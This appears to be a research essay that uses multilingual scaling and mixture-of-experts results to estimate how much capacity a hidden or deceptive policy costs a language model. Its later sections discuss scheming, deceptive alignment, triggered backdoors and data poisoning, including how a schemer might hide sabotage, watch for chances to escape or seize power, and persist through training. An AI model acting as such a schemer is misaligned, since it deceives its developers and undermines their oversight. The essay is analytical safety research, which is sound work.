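Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. For translation, Fernandes and colleagues found that an automatic quality score changed almost in line with the loss. Nobody has shown the same for the small differences in loss that remain in large multilingual models. In those models, a penalty could affect one skill and leave the average loss almost unchanged.

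The ATLAS law is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts (2026)* proposes a law that includes the number of experts, since a mixture-of-experts model can store many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

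## How much do language-specific modules and experts recover?

Enlarging a dense model reduces the coverage penalty but increases the computation needed for each token. Developers have therefore looked for ways to store more parameters while using only some of them at a time. Two early designs, from 2022 and 2024, set parameters aside for particular languages. Mixture-of-experts models instead learn during training which parameters to use for each token, and an October 2026 study measured how much this reduces the penalty.

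### A module for every language

*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced X-MOD, a model with a small module for each language in each of its 12 layers. A French sentence, for example, passes through the French modules and the weights shared by all languages. The user has to specify the language. The shared weights contain 270 million parameters, and each language's modules add 7 million. With 75 languages, X-MOD stores about 795 million parameters but uses only 277 million for any one sentence.

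For comparison, the team trained models with one set of modules shared by all languages. These models matched X-MOD in computation and in the number of parameters available to each language. The team trained both designs on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages.

In one set of runs, every model trained for 125,000 steps, so adding languages left less training for each language. In another, models with more languages trained for longer, up to 269,000 steps, so that the original 13 languages always had the same number of examples. In both sets, the shared model got worse with more languages, while X-MOD stayed level or improved slightly. Since every model also had the same vocabulary, the equal-examples runs are good evidence that sharing weights does harm by itself.

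With 60 languages, X-MOD had a higher average than the shared model on all four tests, by 1 to 4 points. The gains varied by language. On finding names in text, Swahili rose from 57.2 to 73.4, while English fell from 81.5 to 81.4. English gained 0.5 and 1.3 points on two question-answering tests. The researchers trained no single-language models, so the results don't show the fraction of the total loss from sharing that X-MOD recovered.

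The timing of the extra capacity also mattered. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained an ordinary shared model for 100,000 steps, then froze it and trained separate modules for each language for another 25,000. With these late modules, scores still fell as the number of languages grew, as the shared model's did. They conclude that the modules have to be there from the start, though they acknowledge that a different training schedule might have worked better.

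The team could add new languages to X-MOD later by freezing the shared weights and training only a new vocabulary and new modules. To compare this with learning a language from the start, they trained two models on different sets of languages and then added the missing languages to each. Scores on XNLI, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, were about the same whether a language was added later or included from the start.

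### Separate models for pairs of languages

Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, separated the languages much more completely. They made several copies of an existing multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each copy on different languages. They called the collection X-ELM. Each copy, or "expert", is a complete language model that shares no weights with the others after the split.

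The best arrangement for 16 languages was eight experts with two languages each, paired by similarity. The baseline was one joint model that started from the same weights and trained on the same total number of tokens. The table gives perplexity, another measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 3 bits, the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Language | Joint model | Two-language experts |
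|---|---|---|
| English | 12.69 | 12.55 |
| Spanish | 13.87 | 13.69 |
| Swahili | 18.61 | 18.07 |
| Chinese | 13.12 | 11.24 |
| Hindi | 13.68 | 10.52 |
| Average of all 16 | 12.68 | 11.77 |

The experts were better in all 16 languages, but the gain for English was only about 1%. The comparison matched total training but not the amount of text in each language, so some of the larger gains may come from an expert training on more Hindi or Chinese than the joint model did. Test scores improved little or not at all. Without worked examples in the prompt, the experts scored 57.8% on choosing the right ending for a story, compared with 56.1% for the joint model, and on XNLI they scored 44.2%, compared with 44.3%.

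When each language had its own expert, perplexity was higher than with two-language experts for every language except Swahili, which had been paired with the very different Vietnamese. Some single-language experts did worse than even the joint model. A related language can therefore still help a model of this size, at least with the modest amount of further training in these experiments.

Separate copies also protect what a model has already learned. To add Hebrew, the team copied the Arabic expert and trained the copy on both languages. It reached a perplexity of 26.2 on Hebrew, compared with 53.1 for a joint model trained on four new languages at once. The joint model also got worse at the languages left out of this further training, by an average of 1.9 points, while the existing experts did not change. The drawback is storage, since eight experts together hold 13.6 billion parameters.

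### Letting a router choose

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router learns which experts to use for each token, so nobody assigns languages to parameters. Such models may use only 2 to 15% of their parameters for each input, according to *RouterInterp* (2026). *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes mixture-of-experts as the new dominant design for large language models, so results from dense models may not carry over to current systems.

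In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether adding experts reduces the performance lost when a model covers more languages. They trained 64 models, one for each combination of four sizes (93, 190, 349 and 590 million active parameters), four numbers of experts per layer (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four sets of languages (1, 12, 50 and 200). The models with one expert were ordinary dense models. In the others, each token used one expert per layer, so adding experts increased the number of stored parameters but left the number of active ones almost unchanged.

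The smaller sets of languages were contained in the larger ones, which let the team follow the same 12 languages from a 12-language model to a 200-language model. They compared the two at points where both had trained on the same number of tokens in the language they were testing. The 200-language models had a higher loss on average, but the difference shrank as the number of experts grew:

| Experts per layer | Stored parameters, with 190 million active | Rise in loss from 12 to 200 languages | Reduction in penalty | GPU time |
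|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 190 million | 0.0796 | – | 1.00 |
| 4 | 381 million | 0.0648 | 19% | 1.17 |
| 16 | 1.15 billion | 0.0321 | 60% | 1.44 |
| 32 | 2.17 billion | 0.0135 | 83% | 1.69 |

The losses are averages over all four model sizes. In natural logarithms, the usual units for training loss, a rise of 0.0796 means the model typically gives the true token about 8% less probability, and a rise of 0.0135 means a little over 1% less.

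The experts added storage while keeping the amount of arithmetic per token about the same. The largest models with 32 experts stored 9.7 billion parameters and used 590 million of them for each token. A dense model that stored as many would have to use all 9.7 billion for each token. Judging capacity by the computation per token would therefore greatly underestimate how much such a model can hold. The saving was smaller in practice because the 32-expert models took 69% more GPU time, though the team hadn't tried to optimise their speed.

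The penalty clearly shrinks, but the size of the reduction is fairly uncertain. The team repeated the comparison at 190 million active parameters with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random parts of training. The reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%. With two other sets of 12 languages as the starting point, they were 77% and 93%. In a separate set of 64 models with a fixed learning rate, 32 experts removed the average penalty completely.

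### From English alone to 12 languages

The same experiments include a single-language model, which is the better baseline for the argument about hidden policies. The table shows how much the loss on the existing languages rose at each step, again with the same amount of text in each language.

| Languages | Dense | 4 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0.1075 | 0.0485 | 0.0498 | 0.0420 |
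| 12 to 50 | 0.0233 | 0.0212 | 0.0074 | −0.0032 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.0359 | 0.0188 | −0.0017 | −0.0046 |

With 32 experts, adding languages to a model that already had 12 or 50 did no harm on average. Going from English alone to 12 languages still raised English loss by 0.042, about 40% of the dense model's penalty. Most of the improvement came with the first four experts, and increasing the number to 16 or 32 added little. This row is less certain than the others because it covers a single language and a narrower range of training lengths, but it suggests that the 83% figure overstates how much experts recover when the baseline is a network that learns only one thing.

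### Longer training and other texts

In the models with 590 million active parameters, training on 200 languages initially gave a lower loss than training on 12, with either 1 or 32 experts. Later in training, it gave a higher loss. With 32 experts, this reversal took about 2.7 times as much computation as with 1.

The timing is clearest in the repeated runs at 190 million active parameters. The 200-language models with 32 experts were ahead by 0.03 to 0.05 after 2 billion training tokens, but behind by 0.01 to 0.03 after 4 billion. The ATLAS law predicts the same reversal.

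The early advantage may also come from matching the models by how much English they had seen. English made up 19.4% of the 12-language mixture and 5.7% of the 200-language one, so for the same amount of English, a 200-language model had trained on about 3.4 times as much text in total. That gave it more chances to learn what all languages have in common.

Experts became more useful for the 200-language mixture as training went on. After 4 billion tokens, going from 1 expert to 32 lowered the loss of the largest models by 0.168 with 12 languages and by 0.162 with 200. After 32 billion tokens, the reductions were 0.110 and 0.196. One would expect this if the dense 200-language model was running out of capacity.

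But even 32 billion tokens is little training by current standards. At that point, a 200-language model had trained on only about 1.8 billion tokens of English. Since the penalty grew with training, it could exceed 0.0135 in a heavily trained model with 32 experts.

The effect was also weaker on texts from outside the training collection. On two sets of translated texts, 32 experts reduced the rise in loss by 22 to 57% (FLORES) and 20 to 62% (NTREX), depending on model size. These comparisons fixed the total amount of training but not the amount in each language, so part of the rise in loss came from having less text in each of the 12 languages. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the 83%.

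Test scores were even less consistent. Experts raised accuracy on a grammar test more with 200 languages than with 12, but they helped more with 12 on two tests of choosing the right continuation of a text.

### More storage or better separation?

Adding experts lets the model store more and lets the router keep languages apart by sending them to different experts. To separate these effects, the team would have needed to compare models with equal storage but different amounts of routing, trained on the same text.

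A model with 93 million active parameters and 16 experts stores 376 million parameters, nearly the same as the 381 million stored by a model with 190 million active parameters and 4 experts. After the same amount of training computation, the model with 4 experts was better by 0.011 with 12 languages, but the model with 16 experts was better by 0.018 with 200. Storage can't explain that reversal. However, the model with 16 experts used less computation per token and so had trained on about twice as much text, which may matter more when 200 languages have to share it.

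The team also recorded which experts each language used. If experts helped mainly by separating the languages, the link between language and expert should strengthen as the benefit of experts grew. At 190 million active parameters, going from 16 to 32 experts reduced the penalty by a further 0.022 to 0.028 with all three seeds, but the measured link became relatively stronger with one seed and weaker with the other two. This is evidence against separation by language as the main cause, though the router could still reduce interference by separating tokens another way, such as by topic or grammar.

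*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* also gives a reason to doubt that more separation is always better. In the four models it examines, using the same experts across languages was an important source of good multilingual performance. Making a model use the experts that matter for a task in English improved its results on that task in other languages.

The strongest evidence that routing itself has an effect concerns concepts, not languages. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares how cleanly units in experts and dense networks represent single concepts. The units in experts were cleaner even when the dense model had seven times as many active parameters, and the paper attributes the difference more to routing than to capacity. It doesn't measure whether cleaner units reduce the performance lost when languages are added.

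The scaling law that Dag, Srivastava and colleagues fitted to their results is compatible with storage as the main cause. It extends the ATLAS law to include *E*, the number of experts:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A\,E^{\delta}K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,E^{\omega}K^{\psi}N^{\zeta}}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}$$

*K* is still the number of languages, but *N* counts only active parameters and *D*<sub>eff</sub> gives less weight to repeated text. The exponent α depends on the numbers of experts and languages, and β depends on the number of experts. The effects of language coverage, φ and ψ, are the same for any number of experts. Letting them vary barely changed the law's accuracy. The smaller penalty can therefore arise much as it does in a larger dense model, because extra capacity shrinks the term that the added languages multiply.

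The direct measurements are much better evidence than the law's predictions, which are too imprecise to settle the matter. The law's typical error on models left out of the fit was 0.033, 28% lower than that of the best earlier law but still half the size of the effect in question. On a larger model, with 1.15 billion active and 21 billion stored parameters, the error rose to 0.173.

### When the average recovers but most languages don't

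Average performance across languages can return to its old level while many languages remain worse off. The team asked how much more computation a 200-language model would need to do as well as a 50-language model on the original 50 languages. Both models had 190 million active parameters and 32 experts.

| Goal for the original 50 languages | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| Same amount of training text in each | 1.75 times |
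| Same average loss | 1.92 times |
| No language worse than before | 2.32 times |

When the average had recovered, 32 of the 50 languages still had a higher loss than before. The other 18 had improved or stayed level, and their gains offset the declines in the average. The languages that got worse included some with plenty of text and some with little. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that adding 150 languages had not reduced quality.

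### Adding languages to a finished model

Developers can also add experts to a model after its main training. They make copies of an existing block in each layer, freeze the original weights, and train only the copies and the router on text in the new languages. Several methods published in 2025 work this way, and researchers in 2026 studied how many new experts a language needs.

Li and Yanaka (2026), in *NeuronMoE*, added Greek, Turkish and Hungarian separately to Llama-3.2-3B, a dense model from Meta. They counted the individual units in each layer that respond mainly to one language, and gave more experts to layers with more of them. After training the experts on 2 billion tokens of the new language, they trained the router on a mixture that included some text in the old ones. An earlier method, LayerMoE, decided how many experts each layer gets from how similarly it treats the two languages.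 These are the averages over four tests for Greek:

| Model | Experts in all layers | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | – | 64.5 | 45.4 |
| LayerMoE | 84 | 64.1 | 50.3 |
| NeuronMoE | 49 | 64.6 | 48.4 |

English scores barely changed in either case, and since every score comes from a single run, the differences in English are too small to interpret. NeuronMoE used 42% fewer experts but scored about 2 points lower in Greek.

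Adding experts is not enough to protect the old languages. *Lamer-SSL* (2026) applies a similar method to a speech model and includes some of the original training data when adding languages. Without that data, English speech recognition got much worse.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, added Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at the same time. They froze the original block in each layer, added three trainable copies of it, and trained the model on 3 billion tokens of each language. To restore its ability to follow instructions, they added the difference between the weights of Qwen's chat model and its base model to every expert. The comparison models in the table are dense and had the same treatment.

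| Model | Active parameters | Stored parameters | New languages | Original languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model | 7.6 billion | 7.6 billion | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Dense, same new text | 7.6 billion | 7.6 billion | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Dense, twice as much new text | 7.6 billion | 7.6 billion | 73.0 | 77.9 |
| With added experts | 13.3 billion | 24.7 billion | 75.0 | 81.2 |

The dense model lost 3.1 points in its original languages (English, Chinese, Spanish and French), and doubling the new text raised the loss to 4.4. With added experts, the loss was only 1.2 points. Each token used two experts per layer, so the model with experts needed about 1.8 times as much computation as the original, which makes the dense run with twice as much text the fairer comparison.

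The router sent nearly all English tokens to the frozen block. For Hungarian, it used the new experts mostly in the upper layers and relied on the frozen block in the middle ones. Processing Hungarian therefore still used what the original model had learned, and the new experts didn't have to store all of it again.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a version with eight new languages, again with three new experts per layer. Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali still had 3 billion tokens each, and their average fell from 75.0 to 74.4. In the dense model, the same change lowered it from 71.7 to 70.0. In a further test with five new languages, using five new experts instead of three raised the average for those languages only from 70.1 to 70.7, so three experts had almost enough capacity for all five languages.

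## What would the language figures predict for two policies in one model?

The language experiments bear on what we can call the capacity argument against hidden policies. It has four premises:

1. A second policy needs parameters.
2. The first policy loses the use of those parameters.
3. The model therefore performs worse in training.
4. Training favours models that perform better, so it tends to remove a second policy or never produce one.

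The experiments test whether abilities take capacity from each other, and how much performance falls when they do. They don't show how many parameters a hidden policy needs, or whether a small fall in performance would affect training. A policy that needed almost no parameters would barely reduce performance, even in a network with little spare capacity.

Discussions of scheming have paid more attention to a different cost, the extra thinking that a deceptive model has to do.

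### The extra reasoning in scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) divides this thinking into three kinds. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power. It may also undermine its developers before then, for example by putting hidden flaws in code, and then it has to hide what it did.

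Carlsmith thinks deciding to play along probably takes little effort. Checking for opportunities could be much harder, because developers may monitor the model closely and set traps for it. He compares its position to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into committing one. A schemer that waits too long gives humans time to improve their defences, and one that spends too much effort looking for a way out does its task less well. Active sabotage is optional, and it would take even more effort because the schemer could no longer behave exactly like a loyal model.

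The people most worried about scheming tend to expect all these demands on the model to be small. Carlsmith suggests they imagine a model far more capable than its overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game against children.

Even if scheming takes extra capacity, that might not prevent it if scheming also has an advantage. One proposed advantage is that a schemer's goal can be simpler. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to do well in training, so its goal can be one that takes very few parameters to specify. A model that does well because it shares its developers' goal needs that particular goal, which may take more parameters.

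Carlsmith compares the two with invented numbers. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform at most 10,000 steps in a row on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, that is 0.1% of the maximum. He also assumes that specifying a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The saving could be far smaller, because a model with 2<sup>50</sup> concepts could give each one a 50-bit label, and pointing at the right one would take about 50 parameters at one parameter per bit.

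On these numbers, the extra reasoning uses more resources than the simpler goal saves, which is evidence against scheming. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store its decision instead of recomputing it each time. He also doubts that training is sensitive to differences of 0.1%, let alone 0.0001%. Other details, such as when the developers stop training, could easily matter more.

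Carlsmith mentions another way scheming could reduce performance, but he gives it little weight. Someone who stacks bricks for a distant reward may do it less well than someone who loves stacking bricks and has habits and tastes suited to the work. Similarly, a schemer might use some of its machinery for its distant goal, while a non-schemer would use all of it for the task. This is closer to the capacity argument, but he gives no estimate of the size of this effect.

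### Does deception need more parameters?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that a deceptive model doesn't have to be more complex than an honest one, because it doesn't need to store in its weights that it should do what its developers want. It can work this out from its own goal and its knowledge of the world whenever it needs to. This happens in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it processes an input, so it takes extra computation but no extra storage.

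Hubinger divides a model into three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. Any highly capable model needs the first two, so only the goal differs. On this view, the deceptive model may even need fewer parameters, because its goal can be simpler. Its good behaviour in training and its later betrayal both follow from one set of abilities and one goal. The capacity argument's first premise would then fail, or nearly fail.

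Robert Kirk disputes the supposed saving in a comment on the post. He argues that to do well in training, a deceptive model must represent in full detail what its developers want, and its planning procedure must be able to refer to that representation. An honest model with the same representation could refer to it in the same way and use it as its goal, so the two would need about the same number of parameters. This argument removes the advantage Hubinger gives to deception, but it doesn't show that deception needs more parameters than honesty.

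Hubinger accepts that deceptive models are slower and sees some hope in a training process that favours fast ones, but he expects such a process to produce worse models. In an experiment he cites, researchers trained translation models of many sizes, and the smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. Developers build larger models partly because extra computation lets the models use simpler methods that work better on new problems. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's reply that current models don't fit their training data that closely, so the experiment may have little bearing on them.

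An earlier post by Hubinger, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, considers the stronger claim that the fastest program for a task is never deceptive. He argues that this is false if the fastest way to solve some set of tasks is a program that itself learns how to solve them, and if that learning produces deception on at least one task. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* repeats this reply to the claim that a strong enough preference for speed might "squeeze out" the thinking that deception needs. Neither condition is known to hold for real networks, so the stronger claim could still be true of them, but it is unproven.

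### Storing a policy or working it out each time

These arguments involve two costs. A speed cost is the computation a model uses for each token, and a capacity cost is the number of parameters it uses for storage. A forum post, *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive*, makes the difference clear by comparing an honest model with two deceptive ones:

| Model | What it stores | What it works out each time |
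|---|---|---|
| Honest | What the developers want | How to do the task |
| Slow deceiver | A simple goal of its own | That it should play along, what the developers want, and how to do the task |
| Fast deceiver | Its own goal, what the developers want, and a test for whether training is over | Whether training is over, and how to do the task |

The fast deceiver needs everything the honest model has, plus a second goal and a test, so it is slightly larger and slower. The slow deceiver can be smaller than the honest model, but it has to repeat a chain of reasoning every time. Which model training would favour depends on how strongly it rewards speed relative to small size. The post argues that storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out repeatedly, which would favour the honest model. It concedes that the extra size and computation aren't "exorbitant" but says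 that training would never have a reason to add them.

One commenter proposed a mixed design, which stores the test but works out what the developers want. If what they want is complicated, this deceptive model could be smaller than the honest one. The commenter later agreed that it would still be either slower or more complex than an honest model allowed to use the same shortcut. Another commenter objected that real networks probably don't have a separate goal that one could swap for another. That objection also applies to Hubinger's three parts and to Carlsmith's numbers for how much capacity a model needs to point at a goal.

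A second policy can use both parameters and computation, and a model can use more of one to save the other. A dense network has a fixed number of layers, so thinking about its plans leaves fewer steps for the task. As Carlsmith notes, the network can save those steps by storing its decision to play along, but this uses parameters. He adds that training might then keep the stored decision and discard the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that behaves well without an ulterior motive. Parameters and computation are more separate in a mixture-of-experts model, which can store many more parameters without using more computation per token.

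The language evidence concerns capacity. A model stores French words and grammar rather than working them out from English for every sentence, and adding French to a dense model's training leaves the computation per token unchanged. The figures therefore apply best to something like the fast deceiver, which stores a second way of behaving alongside the first. They don't measure how much a slow deceiver would lose by thinking about its plans.

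### From one competence to two

If a second policy takes up as much of the network as a second language does, the ATLAS law gives a rough estimate of the extra capacity it needs. The data used to fit the law cover the step from one language to two, and Longpre and colleagues got similar exponents when they fitted the law separately to each of eight languages.

Based on Longpre and colleagues' figures, a developer who used 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text could add a second competence without making the first worse. But developers don't enlarge a model to make room for a policy they don't know about, so the model's size should stay fixed when the second policy is hidden.

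Suppose each competence also has as much text as the first had alone. With *C* and *T* for the capacity and data terms in a model with one competence, the change in loss is

$$\Delta L = (2^{0.11}-1)\,C-(1-2^{-0.04})\,T \approx 0.079\,C-0.027\,T$$

The table applies this to the hypothetical model used earlier, with the data term again at 0.30. In the last column, each competence gets only half the network, a harsher assumption that roughly matches what Fernandes and colleagues found for translation out of English.

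| Parameters | Capacity term, one competence | Rise from sharing | Change in loss after help from the second competence | Rise if each gets half the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 0.400 | 0.032 | +0.024 | 0.146 |
| 800 million | 0.142 | 0.011 | +0.003 | 0.052 |
| 8 billion | 0.050 | 0.0040 | −0.004 | 0.018 |
| 80 billion | 0.018 | 0.0014 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| 800 billion | 0.006 | 0.0005 | −0.008 | 0.002 |

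The table shows what the law implies, not measurements of policies. The last two rows are also for models much larger than any in the study.

The middle column, the rise from sharing alone, is probably the best guide to a hidden policy, because the next column includes the benefit of the second competence's text, and a hidden policy may have little or no text of its own. A rise of 0.032 means about 3% less probability for the true token. At 800 billion parameters, the reduction is about a twentieth of 1%, or about a fifth of 1% under the harsher assumption.

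The transfer scores for pairs of languages suggest slightly more harm than the law does. Bilingual models needed 12 to 20% more text, which in the hypothetical model corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.005 to 0.008. The law predicts almost no change once the help from transfer is included.

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, a study of more than 100 models and 23 languages, proposes a rival law in which the loss on a family of related languages depends on that family's share of the training text and not on what else is in the mixture. If policies worked the same way, a second policy that took up 1% of training would barely affect the first, however complicated the second was. But when Longpre and colleagues tested this law on mixtures left out of the fit, it predicted the losses less well than their own detailed law, with an *R*² of 0.70 against 0.82.

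### A policy smaller than a language

A hidden policy that reuses the model's existing knowledge would probably take up much less room than a second language. The same law can give a figure for a small policy if we assume that it takes a fraction *q* of the parameters entirely away from the main task. The capacity term then rises by a fraction

$$(1-q)^{-\alpha}-1\approx\alpha q$$

where α is about 0.45. Say the policy needs a million parameters. In the hypothetical model with 80 million, that is 1.25% of the network, and the loss rises by about 0.002. In the model with 8 billion, it is about one part in 8,000, and the loss rises by about 0.000003.

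The penalty for adding a small policy therefore falls much faster with model size than the penalty for adding a second language. In a model ten times larger, the capacity term is smaller, and a policy of fixed size takes up a tenth as much of the model. Together these reduce the penalty about 28-fold. The penalty for a second language falls by only about two thirds over the same range, under the law's assumption that a language takes up the same fraction of any model.

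Carlsmith's invented numbers lead to a similar result. Ten steps are one layer's worth of work in his 1,000-layer network. If scheming made one layer useless for the task, the model would lose 0.1% of its parameters. At a trillion parameters, the law would again predict a rise in loss of about 0.000003. This applies the law far beyond the evidence for it, and losing a layer may do more harm than losing the same number of parameters elsewhere. But the rise would have to be thousands of times larger to match the penalty for a second language in a small network.

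Under the scaling law, these penalties never reach zero, because an extra parameter always lowers the loss a little. A real network might have weights that it doesn't use, in which case adding a small policy could carry no penalty.

### Could training select against so small a difference?

Developers choosing between finished models almost certainly couldn't detect a rise of 0.0005. They rarely have two models that differ only in whether one contains a hidden policy. Even if they did, chance differences between training runs would hide the rise.

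The training program is a more serious candidate, because it works directly on the loss and over a huge amount of text. Hubinger uses bits to measure how strongly training favours one kind of model over another, with each bit doubling the odds. He thinks training probably favours deceptive models, and that it matters a great deal whether developers have to overcome a bias of 10 bits or 10,000.

Suppose training selected between two models by the probability each gives to all the training text, as in a statistical comparison of two hypotheses. Small differences per token would add up, so even a tiny capacity cost would be decisive. Over a trillion tokens, a rise in loss of 0.000003 nats per token comes to about 4 million bits against the model with the hidden policy, and a rise of 0.0005 comes to about 700 million.

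Training, however, adjusts a single set of weights in small steps rather than comparing networks with and without the second policy. It can therefore remove the policy only through a series of small changes that each lower the loss or at least don't raise it. A network that would be better without the policy may have no such path, especially if the freed weights become useful only after many of them have changed together.

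Random variation between batches also matters. Suppose each step pushes a weight by a steady amount *s* in the useful direction and by a random amount of typical size σ in either direction. After *n* steps the steady pushes add up to *ns*, but the random ones partly cancel and add up to only about σ√*n*. The steady push catches up when

$$n\approx\left(\frac{\sigma}{s}\right)^2$$

If the steady push is a thousandth of the random one, this takes about a million steps. The version of XLM-R that Blevins and colleagues retrained ran for 1.5 million steps, but the bilingual models of Seto and colleagues ran for only 200,000. Real training is more complicated, because the pushes on each weight change as the other weights move. Still, the calculation shows why a small disadvantage might matter in a long training run and not in a short one.

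Training might put no pressure on some hidden policies. If the weights that hold a policy have no effect on the model's output during training, changing them slightly doesn't change the loss, so their gradient is zero even if they could be useful for the main task. Many training programs shrink every weight a little at each step, a form of regularisation, and this could slowly erase weights that do nothing. A schemer differs because the reasoning behind its good behaviour does affect its output in training. Hubinger expects little pressure from training to change such a model's goal, apart from regularisation, because any long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour.

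Developers could try to raise both the speed cost and the capacity cost of a second policy. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation and making them plan in readable text, which would raise the speed cost, though he warns that these steps could also make the models less useful. To raise the capacity cost, developers could train a smaller network on more text, so that the main task has a use for nearly every parameter. Some already do this for other reasons, as with the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 28 trillion tokens. The capacity cost should be highest in models like that, but models that small are also less likely to be capable of scheming.

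## Is a hidden policy enough like a second language?

Whether those estimates apply to a hidden policy depends on how closely it resembles a second language. Suppose a model usually responds to an input *x* with behaviour *A*, but switches to behaviour *B* when some test *t* gives the result 1:

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}A(x) & \text{if } t(x)=0\\ B(x) & \text{if } t(x)=1\end{cases}$$

The extra capacity the model needs is then roughly

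$$\text{extra capacity}\approx S(t)+S(B\mid A)$$

where *S*(*t*) is the room for the test, and *S*(*B* | *A*) is the room for the new behaviour in a network that already has the old one. When developers add French to an English model, the test is easy and nearly all the extra capacity goes to French words and grammar. With a hidden policy, the new behaviour could be small and the test could be the hard part.

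### Why the language figures may be too high

A model that inserts flaws into its code only when a request mentions a particular company has to understand the request, know the programming language and know what flaws look like. It needs all of this for its ordinary work too, since it can't avoid or fix flaws it can't recognise. Only the choice to insert the flaw is new, so the language figures probably greatly overestimate how much capacity such a policy needs. They would be more accurate for a policy that required skills the main task never uses.

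Researchers have looked for this kind of reuse in models with a harmless trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English and French models that switch from English into French or German after three particular Latin words. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the attention heads in these models, which are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They listed the ten heads that mattered most for the triggered switch and the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. If *k* heads are on both lists, the index is

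$$J=\frac{k}{20-k}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. The expected index for two random lists would be below 0.01.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French switch through the 8-billion-parameter model and found a mixture of new and shared parts. Many attention heads in the early layers together detect the trigger, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, the signal takes a form that differs from the model's usual representation of French, though this finding is less certain than the others because the model has no stable direction for French there to compare the signal with. The last layer then processes the signal in the same way as ordinary French.

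Reuse of existing parts is more likely in this case because the triggered behaviour is a language the model already knows. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful behaviours reuse existing parts in the same way.

The language figures may also be too high because the ATLAS experiments gave every language an equal share of training, while a hidden policy might get a tiny share or none.

### Why they may be too low

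Nearly every word of a French sentence shows that it is French, so a model needs little capacity to identify the language. Recognising a company's name could also take very little. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a single unit that reads and writes all of them has roughly 10,000 parameters, about a millionth of the network. Real networks may use more, since the recogniser that Kulumba and colleagues found is spread over many attention heads. Model size also seems to help, since the triggers worked over 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and over 98% in the two larger ones.

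A schemer has to tell a real opportunity from a trap, which is much harder than telling French from English. This could take far more capacity, in which case the language figures would be too low. However, the model may already have part of what it needs. Carlsmith expects models that do real-world tasks to learn that they are models in training, because this knowledge helps with the tasks. A schemer would then only have to add the ability to judge opportunities.

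A hidden policy may also have to give very different outputs for almost identical inputs. Two requests for the same program might differ only in the company's name, yet the policy might require sound code for one and flawed code for the other. Networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly, so training on one request also changes the response to the other. Languages have a mild form of this problem, as with the word "u" in Rahbar's English and Croatian data. With a hidden policy the overlap is almost complete, so interference could be worse than between any two languages. An accurate test for which policy applies would remove most of this interference, just as a third weight would have ended the conflict between Spanish and Chinese in the two-weight model.

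### What happens to a policy that training never uses?

Training on French text improves a model's French because each sentence lowers its loss on French, but training doesn't reward a policy that stays dormant throughout. Such a policy may never form, and nothing maintains it if it does. This makes a hidden policy less likely to exist, but it doesn't change how much capacity one would use.

Sharing weights with the main task could make a dormant policy more fragile. Every update to those weights could damage the policy, and no later training step would repair the damage. The policies that need the least extra capacity might therefore disappear fastest.

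Triggered behaviours can fade with further training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had a triggered behaviour and continued to fine-tune it on ordinary examples only. After 100,000 examples, the trigger hardly ever worked. A trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch into German also faded as pretraining continued, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how the model had learned it. Both behaviours could have faded even if the models had capacity to spare.

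A schemer is better protected because it uses its planning and its goal throughout training. Its goal could still drift from one long-term aim to another, a possibility Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, but the model would remain a schemer.

### Is a schemer one policy or two?

A deeper objection to the comparison is that *A*, *B* and *t* together form a single mapping from inputs to outputs, which is all that "policy" means. Dividing the mapping in two helps to estimate how much capacity it needs only if the network stores the two behaviours separately. On the usual account of scheming, as in Hubinger's description, the good behaviour and the later betrayal both come from one goal and one way of making plans, so the network doesn't store them separately.

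On this account, *S*(*B* | *A*) is close to zero, and scheming mainly requires the model to do extra reasoning, which the language figures don't measure.

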